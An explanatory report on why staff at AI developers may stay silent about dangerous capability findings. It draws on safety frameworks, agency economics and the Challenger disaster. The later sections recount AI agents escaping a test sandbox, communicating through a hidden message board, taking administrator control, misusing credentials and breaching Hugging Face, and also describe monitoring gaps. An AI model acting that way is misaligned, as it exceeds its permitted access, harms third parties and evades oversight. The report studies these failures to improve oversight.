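# Why staff at AI developers may not follow capability-reporting policies

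## What AI developers' reporting policies ask of staff

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. It learns what a new model can do by testing it, and its employees see the results first. The company's capability-reporting policy is the set of rules on what staff must write down about those results, whom they must tell, which findings must reach someone with the power to act, and which must stay inside the company. Some of these rules are in contracts and internal handbooks. The most visible are in the company's safety framework, a published plan that links dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions.

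METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies, and developers began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve. Nine set capability thresholds, and all twelve include some provision for accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party. Companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept to their policies, although laws in California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some of the same steps.

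### One result on its way up

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model must have safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and must have safeguards while it is still in development.

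Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased OpenAI model's hacking ability with a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The evaluator has to decide whether the test ran properly, whether the model showed its full ability, and whether to mention an odd passage in the logs. These decisions are technical and look minor, but they matter because OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A reassuring score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

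The results then go into a Capabilities Report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". The framework does not specify who writes the report or what counts as "noteworthy". In an ordinary company hierarchy, the evaluator's team lead would largely decide what to include, and therefore what the people above them read.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not and recommend nothing further, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. Before OpenAI deploys a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a Safeguards Report on the planned protections, how well they work and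 what risk remains, then recommends whether to deploy the model.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation; OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports and information from management. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but does not promise to send it every result, so much of what the committee knows depends on what management passes on.

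Finally, OpenAI commits to reporting some information outside the company. For major deployments, it undertakes to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks safety or intellectual property requires them. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers reporting to regulators. OpenAI (2026) announced this framework in May. It is written around legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. Under the new framework, the company determines after each safety incident whether the law requires it to tell an authority, and by when.

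Part of this process became public in the case of Astra, an OpenAI model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that preliminary tests in August left the company unable to rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and that it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had been rated Critical, the first time the company had given that rating. An unwelcome result can therefore get through the whole reporting process, even when it delays the company's work. Readers cannot judge from this case how often results stop short, because a finding that a team lead never passes on is not announced.

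### Four duties, four failures

People along this chain have four duties. They record findings so that others can check them later. They report findings to the person or group the policy names. When a finding needs action, they escalate it to someone who can stop a test or hold back a release. With people outside the company, they either disclose or withhold a finding, depending on what it is and who is asking.

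Escalating a report means getting it urgent attention, which filing it does not guarantee. For example, an evaluator might file a Capabilities Report about a model that is attacking a real server, only for the report to wait a week for the next meeting. OpenAI's policy includes a "fast-track" for such cases, under which the Safety Advisory Group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with the chief executive. The clause does not specify which employees may request it.

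Staff may have to disclose a fact to some people and withhold it from others. If a model has found a new attack technique, they must report it to the Safety Advisory Group, and perhaps to a regulator, but must not tell a friend at another company. OpenAI also has more controls to enforce withholding than disclosure. It screens its personnel, limits and logs access to unreleased models, and monitors for anomalous activity by insiders, but neither of its two frameworks describes a routine check that evaluators have reported everything they saw.

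Each duty can fail, and the failures that matter here are of four kinds. The examples are invented.

- Silence: an evaluator sees a model copy a password out of a test log, decides it is probably a glitch, and mentions it to nobody.
- Distortion: a team lead changes "the model left the test network twice" to "minor containment anomalies" before the report goes up.
- Unauthorised disclosure: an engineer sends a screenshot of an unreleased model's biology scores to a former colleague at a rival firm.
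- Leaders bypassing their own rule: a chief executive launches a model on Friday although the tests that the framework requires before launch will not finish until Monday.

People can breach these policies for very different reasons. An engineer who leaks may want to show off, or may have tried every internal route and given up. Some decisions by leaders that look like bypasses are also allowed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive the final decision, so a chief executive who reads the Safety Advisory Group's advice and rejects it has followed the framework. Launching a covered model without the required tests would breach it. So would launching a High model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but that breach would be very hard to prove because the chief executive also decides, subject to the board, whether the safeguards are sufficient.

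### What the clauses contain

Under these documents, staff can report two kinds of problem to people above them in the company. An incident report covers an event, such as a model accessing a system it should not access. A noncompliance report covers a breach of the company's own safety framework by the company or its staff.

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company says incidents may come to light in several ways, including automated monitoring, "employee escalation", user feedback, and reports from regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is, notify the right teams, investigate, and look for the root cause. The public framework sets no deadline for employees to escalate an incident and doesn't list what they must report. The plan itself may do both, since the framework only summarises it.

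Under OpenAI's internal Raising Concerns Policy, any employee "can" raise concerns about possible noncompliance with the framework. Because this is optional, an employee who notices that a colleague has broken the framework and keeps quiet has not violated the clause. OpenAI promises to track and "appropriately investigate" the concerns it receives, and to take corrective action where it substantiates them. It also promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An evaluator can use this summary to check whether a finding reached the group intact.

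The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of casualties in the *Preparedness Framework*. A finding can therefore fall under only the first document, and the employee who makes it may not know which rule applies. OpenAI commits to drafting and carrying out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, but only for the purposes of the EU's Code of Practice.

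The rules staff had to follow were also changing in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. It was still preparing the new version in mid-August 2026, two weeks before the Astra designation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that dates largely from 2023. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered initial guidelines for the safety documentation the company thinks should precede further frontier training. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them.

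Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to go ahead. They must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so staff can get written objections past the people they are criticising. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models make the added risk small, the board and the trust must approve the report. The board also receives quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, including unsubstantiated ones. Since early 2026, Anthropic has let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

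Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has much less on this subject. An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify, decides whether the remaining risk of a deployment is acceptable. The one-paragraph governance section mentions "escalation procedures" without describing them. The document names no channel through which staff can report noncompliance, though Google may well have such channels elsewhere in its company rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the governance section "thin" and judges the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

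### Why staff know the strongest models best

Once a model is public, customers, academics and journalists test it, and any of them can contradict the developer. During internal deployment, when the company uses a model internally before or without releasing it publicly, almost everyone who knows what the model can do is an employee, apart from any outside testers the company has let in.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, internal deployment for practical work, and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company can also stop a model partway, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the longer a developer holds back its best models, the longer outsiders depend on its staff for news of them. Models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the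 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools, so it depends less on an employee happening to notice something.

The frameworks apply less strictly to internal use than to public releases. OpenAI tests AI agents that only staff use if the agents substantially advance the frontier, but its promise to publish results covers major deployments. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight. Google DeepMind's governance function must approve "high-risk" internal deployments when a model could speed up AI research or undermine human control, but the safeguards against misuse apply only to external release.

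Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than any model it has already analysed in public. If the employee who sees the first signs does not report them, Anthropic may never make that determination, and the 30-day deadline would not apply.

### Mistakes, noncompliance and concealment

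Staff can follow a reporting policy and still file a wrong report. An evaluator may run every required test, report all the results, and still conclude that a model cannot do something it can. OpenAI allows for such honest mistakes by treating test results as a lower bound on capability. Noncompliance means not doing what the policy requires, for whatever reason. Someone may have forgotten, never read the clause, or assumed a colleague had sent the report. Concealment means knowing of a finding and acting to keep it from someone entitled to it. A careful person can do this while following the letter of the rules, for instance by putting the one alarming result in an appendix that nobody will open.

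Outsiders can find it hard to establish noncompliance even when the facts are public. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts that in February 2026, safety experts claimed OpenAI had failed to put required safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require them in that instance. In July, experts again questioned its compliance with the same rule.

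The policy's wording leaves some room for disagreement. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but doesn't define "large-scale". The adjacent description of the risk refers to danger "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods, which a reader could take as a condition on the requirement. The critics' reading seems better supported, since the requirement itself contains no such condition. But even their reading supports only a charge of noncompliance. Showing concealment would require evidence that someone at OpenAI knew the safeguards were missing, believed the policy required them, and kept that from the Safety Advisory Group or the board.

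## Why an employee may stay silent

Economists have a standard model for someone who works on another person's behalf and knows things that person does not. Ross (1973) defined the agent as acting for the principal "in a particular domain of decision problems". The agent chooses what to do, but chance also affects the outcome, and the principal can reward only what the principal can see. At an AI developer, an evaluator who tests an unreleased model is an agent, and her closest principal is her manager.

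*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes two ways a principal can lack information, called hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does and cannot infer it from the result, because luck also affects the result. For example, a patient whose condition gets worse cannot tell whether the doctor was careless. Hidden information means that the agent knows something the principal does not, so the principal may watch every decision the agent makes and still not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a factory in a centrally planned economy, whose managers know how much it could produce but may hide this from the planners because a modest target is easier to meet.

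An evaluator has both advantages over her manager. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, the manager cannot tell whether the model is weak or the evaluator made only a half-hearted attempt to draw out its ability. She may also be the only person who saw something odd in the logs. A team that wants to ship has a motive like the factory's to prefer a lower score, because a High rating can delay a release at OpenAI.

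### Rewards for the measured part of the job

A company might respond by paying people for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this can make things worse when the employer can measure only some parts of a job. In one of their examples, critics of tying teachers' pay to students' test scores feared that teachers would put more effort into the basic skills tested and less into curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. An evaluator whose manager counts finished tests is in a similar position. An hour spent puzzling over a strange log entry adds nothing to the count and leaves less time for the next test.

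In their model, the employee receives a fixed sum plus an amount α for each unit of measured performance. If the employer can measure one task and cannot measure the other at all, the best value of α is:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how quickly effort on one makes the other more burdensome. The employee's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement.

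Most of the argument depends on the numerator. If an employee does not mind risk, r is zero and the denominator is 1. Suppose also that B₁ = 10, B₂ = 12 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5. If the two tasks did not compete for her effort, the best bonus would be 10 per unit. Because they do, it is 10 − 6 = 4. If B₂ were above 20, the best bonus would be negative, and the employer would want to discourage the measured task even though it is useful.

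Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a flat wage can be the best contract. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, but if the owner pays any bonus for speed, the builder will put all their effort into finishing quickly. On a flat wage, the builder will still do a certain amount of work and is willing to divide it as the owner asks. The proof assumes that people do not dislike all work, which seems reasonable for safety evaluators.

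The model also implies that an employer who can split the work between two people should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. A developer following this advice would not pay launch bonuses to the people who read the logs. A flat salary does not remove every reward, though, because managers still decide whom to promote.

### Supervisors who cover for the people they supervise

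Managers are supposed to catch what their staff leave out, but they may have their own reasons to leave it out. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed organisations with three levels: a principal, a supervisor, and an agent who does the productive work. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample and tells the owner how many are bad. If the owner can see every payment among the three, the owner can get truthful reports cheaply by paying the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

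The arrangement breaks down if the worker and the engineer can trade favours that the owner cannot see. The worker loses money when the engineer reports faulty parts, so both can gain if the engineer reports fewer and the worker returns the favour. In the most extreme version of Tirole's model, where the owner sees only that the parts have arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer at all. Tirole expects most such favours not to be money. As evidence that these coalitions exist, Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier's studies of French organisations, in which foremen mostly sided with their workers and told their superiors little about their own shops.

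An evaluator can be either the agent or the supervisor in Tirole's model. She is the agent when her team lead decides how to describe her findings to the Safety Advisory Group. She is the supervisor when she inspects a model built by other engineers, who may later fix her tools or recommend her for a better project. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover deals in which the supervisor and agent agree in advance that the supervisor will not monitor. At an AI developer, this would mean not running a test that might produce an awkward result, so that there is no result to hide.

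Tirole argued that organisations guard against collusion by relying on impersonal rules and by limiting how long people work together, since long relationships make collusion easier to sustain. OpenAI's preset threshold scores are one such rule, because they leave the evaluator less discretion.

### Principals above principals

The evaluator's manager is also an agent, because managers answer to executives and executives answer to the board. A safety framework is in effect a promise by the whole company to the public, so the company can be seen as the public's agent. Arrow used the term this broadly when he wrote that in pollution control, society can be the principal and the polluter the agent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a framework and essentially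 everyone else, including senior management, the board and colleagues with limited visibility.

An employee with so many principals can serve one by failing another. If a manager asks an evaluator to leave a finding out of the report until after launch and she agrees, she has obeyed her manager but kept the finding from the board. Leaders can also stay silent. An executive who decides that a rule does not apply this time has the same information advantage over the board that the evaluator has over her manager. The public is in the weakest position because it cannot set anyone's pay or dismiss anyone. It learns only what the company chooses to publish, unless the law requires disclosure or an insider speaks out.

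### The evaluator's choice in numbers

Suppose an evaluator has seen a result that the policy requires her to report. On the incentive account, she reports it if

q·b + p·F > c

Here q is the chance that her report changes the decision, and b is the value she puts on that change. The chance that someone discovers her silence is p, the penalty for staying silent is F, and the harm that reporting does to her career is c. The units are arbitrary. She need not be selfish, since b is large if she cares a great deal about preventing harm.

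Suppose she thinks the report has a 20% chance of changing the decision (q = 0.2) and values the change at 100. If she stays silent, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out (p = 0.05), and she would face a penalty of 200 on the same scale. Reporting would strain her relationship with her manager and slow her promotion, a harm she puts at 60. The left side is 20 + 10 = 30, which is less than 60, so she stays silent. If the company then starts comparing logs with reports and p rises to 0.3, the left side becomes 20 + 60 = 80, and she reports.

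The check does not have to be perfect. Holmstrom (1979) discusses earlier models in which monitoring catches a shirking agent only some of the time, and in this example a detection rate above one in five is enough. But checks work only if there is also a penalty for staying silent. Where reporting is optional, as it is under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, that penalty may be close to zero. If F = 0, the left side stays at 20 no matter how good the checks are.

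The way a developer pays its staff affects several of these terms:

- **Launch bonuses.** The evaluator loses her bonus only if her report delays the launch, so the bonus reduces b. In the case where p is 0.3, it would have to be worth more than 100 to her, the whole value she puts on changing the decision, before it silenced her. A bonus for the whole team also raises c, because her colleagues lose money too and may know whom to blame.
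- **Equity.** Shares pull in both directions. A delay may lower their value, which reduces b, but a disaster after launch could lower it much further, which increases b. The balance depends partly on whether she can sell before the harm becomes known. Shares that she would forfeit on dismissal raise F if the company dismisses people for silence, and c if it dismisses people for reporting.
- **Deadlines.** These mostly favour silence. Executives who have announced a date are harder to persuade, which lowers q, and a late report disrupts more people's work, which raises c. If nobody has time to reread the logs, p falls as well.

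The inequality is a weak explanation of past decisions, because nobody can observe an evaluator's q or b and one can always choose values that fit what she did. It is more useful for predicting how behaviour will shift when a company changes one of the terms.

### How a warning gets lost on the way up

If five people stand between the evaluator and the chief executive, and each passes a warning on with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the chief executive is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. About two in three warnings would be lost, even though each person is fairly reliable. For nine in ten to get through, each person would have to pass on about 98% of the warnings they receive.

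The length of the chain also affects whether the evaluator reports. If the chief executive would act on 60% of the warnings that arrive, the evaluator's chance of changing the decision is 0.33 × 0.6, or about 0.2, which is the value of q in the example. If she could report directly to the chief executive, q would be 0.6 and the left side would be 60 + 10 = 70, so she would report even with the original weak checks.

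This calculation treats the five decisions as independent, which they probably are not. Everyone finds a well-documented warning easier to pass on than a vague one, so more warnings will get through than calculated, and those will tend to be the obvious ones. But the calculation also counts a warning as delivered even if someone has softened it on the way to, say, "minor containment anomalies", which may not be of much use to the chief executive.

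### Confusion, loyalty and shared rewards

Some employees stay silent because they do not realise that they have anything to report. A phrase like OpenAI's "noteworthy observations" leaves them to guess what counts. Arrow's general explanation for such vagueness is that detailed contracts are costly to write, understand and enforce. If vague rules cause the silence, mistakes should go in both directions, with some evaluators reporting trivial glitches and others leaving out serious ones. Two teams with the same pay and deadline would also report different things, and clearer wording should improve reporting even if the company leaves pay and penalties unchanged. If incentives are the cause, errors should lean towards whatever suits the launch.

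Loyalty is harder to separate from incentives, because it can always be counted as a larger c in the inequality. But it would lead to some behavior that career concerns would not explain. An evaluator would promptly report a software fault but hesitate if a friend had introduced it. She might still protect the friend in her last week at the company, when her manager can no longer do much to her career. A cash reward might even make her less willing to report, if being paid to get a colleague in trouble feels worse than doing it for nothing. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found that rewards increased whistleblowing in the laboratory. But in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment at Afghanistan's education ministry, rewards cut reporting from 15% to 10% among employees who thought their absent colleagues might face penalties.

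Alternatively, shared rewards may make groups less honest. *Incentives for dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment at two conferences in Germany with 95 internal auditors, whose job is to report accurately on other parts of their company. Each auditor had three minutes to find the ten wrong answers in a list of 30 sums, then received the correct answers and marked another participant's sheet. They did this three times, each under a different pay scheme that included a fixed €2. Under individual pay, an auditor also earned €2 per point. In competition, the higher scorer of two auditors earned €4 per point and the other earned nothing for their points. In a team, each of the two earned €1 for every point that either of them scored. For 50 of the auditors, pay depended on the marks they gave one another, while for the other 45 it depended on the experimenters'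 marking.

The 50 auditors gave accurate marks on average under individual pay. In competition they marked their rivals down by 22%, and in teams they marked their teammates up by 16%. The share of untruthful marks was 14% under individual pay, 26% in competition and 30% in teams. Eleven auditors gave their teammate a perfect score, but only two teammates had earned one. *Incentives for Dishonesty* (Balafoutas, Czermak and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern among students.

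The incentive account predicts most of this, since every point an auditor added to a teammate's score was worth €1 to the auditor. The experimenters had also told the auditors that a false mark would have no consequences, so p·F was zero. The account fits less well with the 70% who marked truthfully in the team round and the 29 of the 50 who did so in all three rounds. Some of the false marks may also have been careless, since 27% of the marks in the individual round were wrong even among auditors whose marks had no effect on pay.

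The stronger evidence for a separate group effect comes from an earlier experiment by Conrads and colleagues, which Balafoutas and colleagues describe. People reported die rolls for money, and they lied more when two people split the proceeds equally, although each liar then kept less of the gain. The incentive account predicts less lying in that case. People may feel less responsible when the payment depends on several reports, an explanation for which Conrads and colleagues found support. They may also find it easier to excuse a lie that helps a partner. If the same holds at an AI developer, a bonus shared by a team could distort its reports more than a larger bonus for one person.

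It is unclear how far this applies to dangerous capabilities. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 10,923 participants, found that groups were more dishonest when third parties suffered no harm. An evaluator's silence could harm many people, but the harm is uncertain and may be months away, so she could plausibly treat her silence like the harmless lies in these experiments.

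### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The explanation that differs most from the incentive account comes from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to hold in hot gas. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

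The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first expected to find that NASA managers had knowingly gambled. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* calls this the "amoral calculator" model, in which a firm breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it loses. The reasoning is much the same as in the evaluator's inequality. But when she read the documents behind the official inquiry, she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it.

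*NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006) explains how careful people reached such a bad result. The design allowed no erosion of the O-rings. When engineers found some on the second shuttle flight, they analysed it, calculated that the seals could tolerate even more damage, and accepted it. This set a precedent for later decisions. Flights with little or no damage often followed damaged ones, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Other damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that they did not expect it again. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted, and NASA lowered the problem's official risk rating. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance.

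The same thing could happen at an AI developer. For example, a model might try to reach a blocked website during a test, and the team might trace this to a configuration error and make a note. By the tenth time, they might record it as "known behaviour". If this is why staff are silent, an evaluator with nothing at stake will be as quiet as one who could lose a large bonus, because neither sees anything to report. Higher penalties will not help, since nobody expects to be punished for something everyone has approved. Staff should become less likely to report the behaviour each time it recurs without harm, even if pay and deadlines stay the same. The written record should also contain signed approvals with reasons, rather than the gaps or softened wording left by someone hiding a result.

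The silence was more complete before NASA's second shuttle disaster, the loss of Columbia and its crew in 2003. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings before the Challenger disaster, but Vaughan found no similar paper trail about the foam that broke off the fuel tank during launches, a piece of which led to the loss of Columbia. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat tiles since the design stage and budgeted for replacing them, so after the first flight it classed the foam damage as a maintenance problem.

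The Challenger case does not rule out incentives, however. Vaughan traces the acceptance of damage partly to tight budgets and launch schedules, which turned NASA's technical culture into a "culture of production". NASA halted flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, but the schedule left no time to study ambiguous ones thoroughly. The Thiokol engineers also spoke up before the launch, but managers with an important customer to please overruled them. So the two explanations can work together. Schedule pressure discourages people from looking hard at the first anomaly, and after it recurs enough times without harm, they accept it even without the pressure. Anyone reading the records of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face has to allow for both explanations.

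## How warnings were lost at OpenAI before the July 2026 breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. These agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They ran in a sandbox, a closed environment with no intended route to the internet, but they went looking for the answers online. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

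In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. It mainly covers the agents and the security flaws, but it also records the dates of several occasions when staff noticed something wrong, and what they decided to do.

### What one team saw in late May

By 26 May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared internal store of software packages, and some had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, "an internal team" saw an agent using the store to exchange messages, as well as instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or mention anyone the team told.

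Staff were finding similar behaviour elsewhere. In September OpenAI published six further incidents, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for several of them. In one, a model answering a routine question about earnings found an exposed access key and used it without authorisation. In another, a model uploaded a file to the public internet so that it could cite the file as a source. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates uploads of this kind to October and January, so OpenAI took months to find them and almost four more months to publish them. In the July breach, the agents again used exposed credentials and moved files to outside services.

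Probably no rule clearly required the team to escalate. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in force since January, "asks" staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not settled. Managers have a firmer duty to "promptly escalate issues". But these duties, like the steps in OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, begin only after someone decides that they are looking at a concern or a potential incident. The team could easily have seen an agent leaving notes in a package store as just a curiosity.

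The May observation may have been the most valuable of the early signals. On 8 July, agents built a new message board, and the model behind them had trained while the first board was running. If the people in charge of that training had heard about the first board in May, they could have closed it before the model learned to use it.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

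So the warning reached people whose job was to respond to it, and they understood much of it. The word "advised" suggests that someone else had the final say, but OpenAI does not name that person or give the reasons for the advice. One plausible reason is that responders may have taken the scanning and improvised routes for a vigorous attempt at the test, since ExploitGym tests models on hacking. That would resemble the response of NASA's engineers to the damaged O-rings, which they investigated, explained and accepted. There is less evidence for an explanation based on incentives. Stopping the run would have delayed somebody's results, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that the on-call staff stood to gain from letting it continue.

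Some press coverage merges this decision with the earlier one. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's own account, the on-call staff gave their advice a month after the team's observation, and OpenAI does not suggest that they knew what the team had seen. If they had known that agents had already reached the internet in May, they would have had a much stronger reason to stop the run.

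### The outage and the restart

The agents stayed active in the package store for another week, until their traffic brought it down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software.

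According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at this point, although on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The information therefore got lost among people who all worked on incident response, and it cannot have had many people to pass through. OpenAI's statement does not specify how this happened. Perhaps nobody told the leaders about the June findings, or perhaps they received a note that mentioned a message board and did not see why it mattered.

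OpenAI may have lost warnings partly because its Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan is separate from its plan for AI safety incidents. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and handled it as one by fixing the vulnerability, telling the vendor and restoring the service. Specialists in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, would probably also have asked why agents in separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI now accepts that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories".

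Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart. A leader who knew about the message board would have had good reason to wait, because fixing one flaw does not stop cooperating agents from finding another. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had already gone to the local police without knowing whose agents were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

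OpenAI's staff connected the attack on Hugging Face to the company's models because agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Responders started shutting down the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its models were probably involved, and announced the incident on 21 July.

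For nine days after the first intrusion, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report, and nobody seems to have withheld the finding. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, argues that the agents had not hidden from OpenAI and that the company "just didn't look". OpenAI's later description largely supports this harsh criticism. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

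Warnings could lead to action where OpenAI did watch closely. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* describes an experimental model that kept trying to get around its restrictions. The model once posted to public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after staff had told it to use only the messaging service Slack. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, fixed the weaknesses and resumed on a smaller scale.

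### Two employees write to executives

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the breach. According to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, the two wrote in emails that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that no additional security protocols followed.

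According to a summary printed with the syndicated article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues. This does not address what the executives wrote. The reporters saw the messages in which the employees described their worries, which is good evidence that the warning existed. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the word of the employees, who spoke without authorisation.

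The emails were about monitoring in general, and it is not clear whether the employees wrote them before or after the team's observation in May, but the gap they described proved important. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. The executives may not have had so capable a system available when the emails arrived, but by the newspaper's account they put the release date ahead of a costly precaution.

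Marcus blames greed and calls for the board to replace OpenAI's management. Of everything that happened in the months before the breach, the executives' reported reply best fits the incentive account, since they gave the deadline as their reason. It is unclear whether they broke a rule, because no public OpenAI policy from that period clearly required them to add the monitoring the employees wanted.

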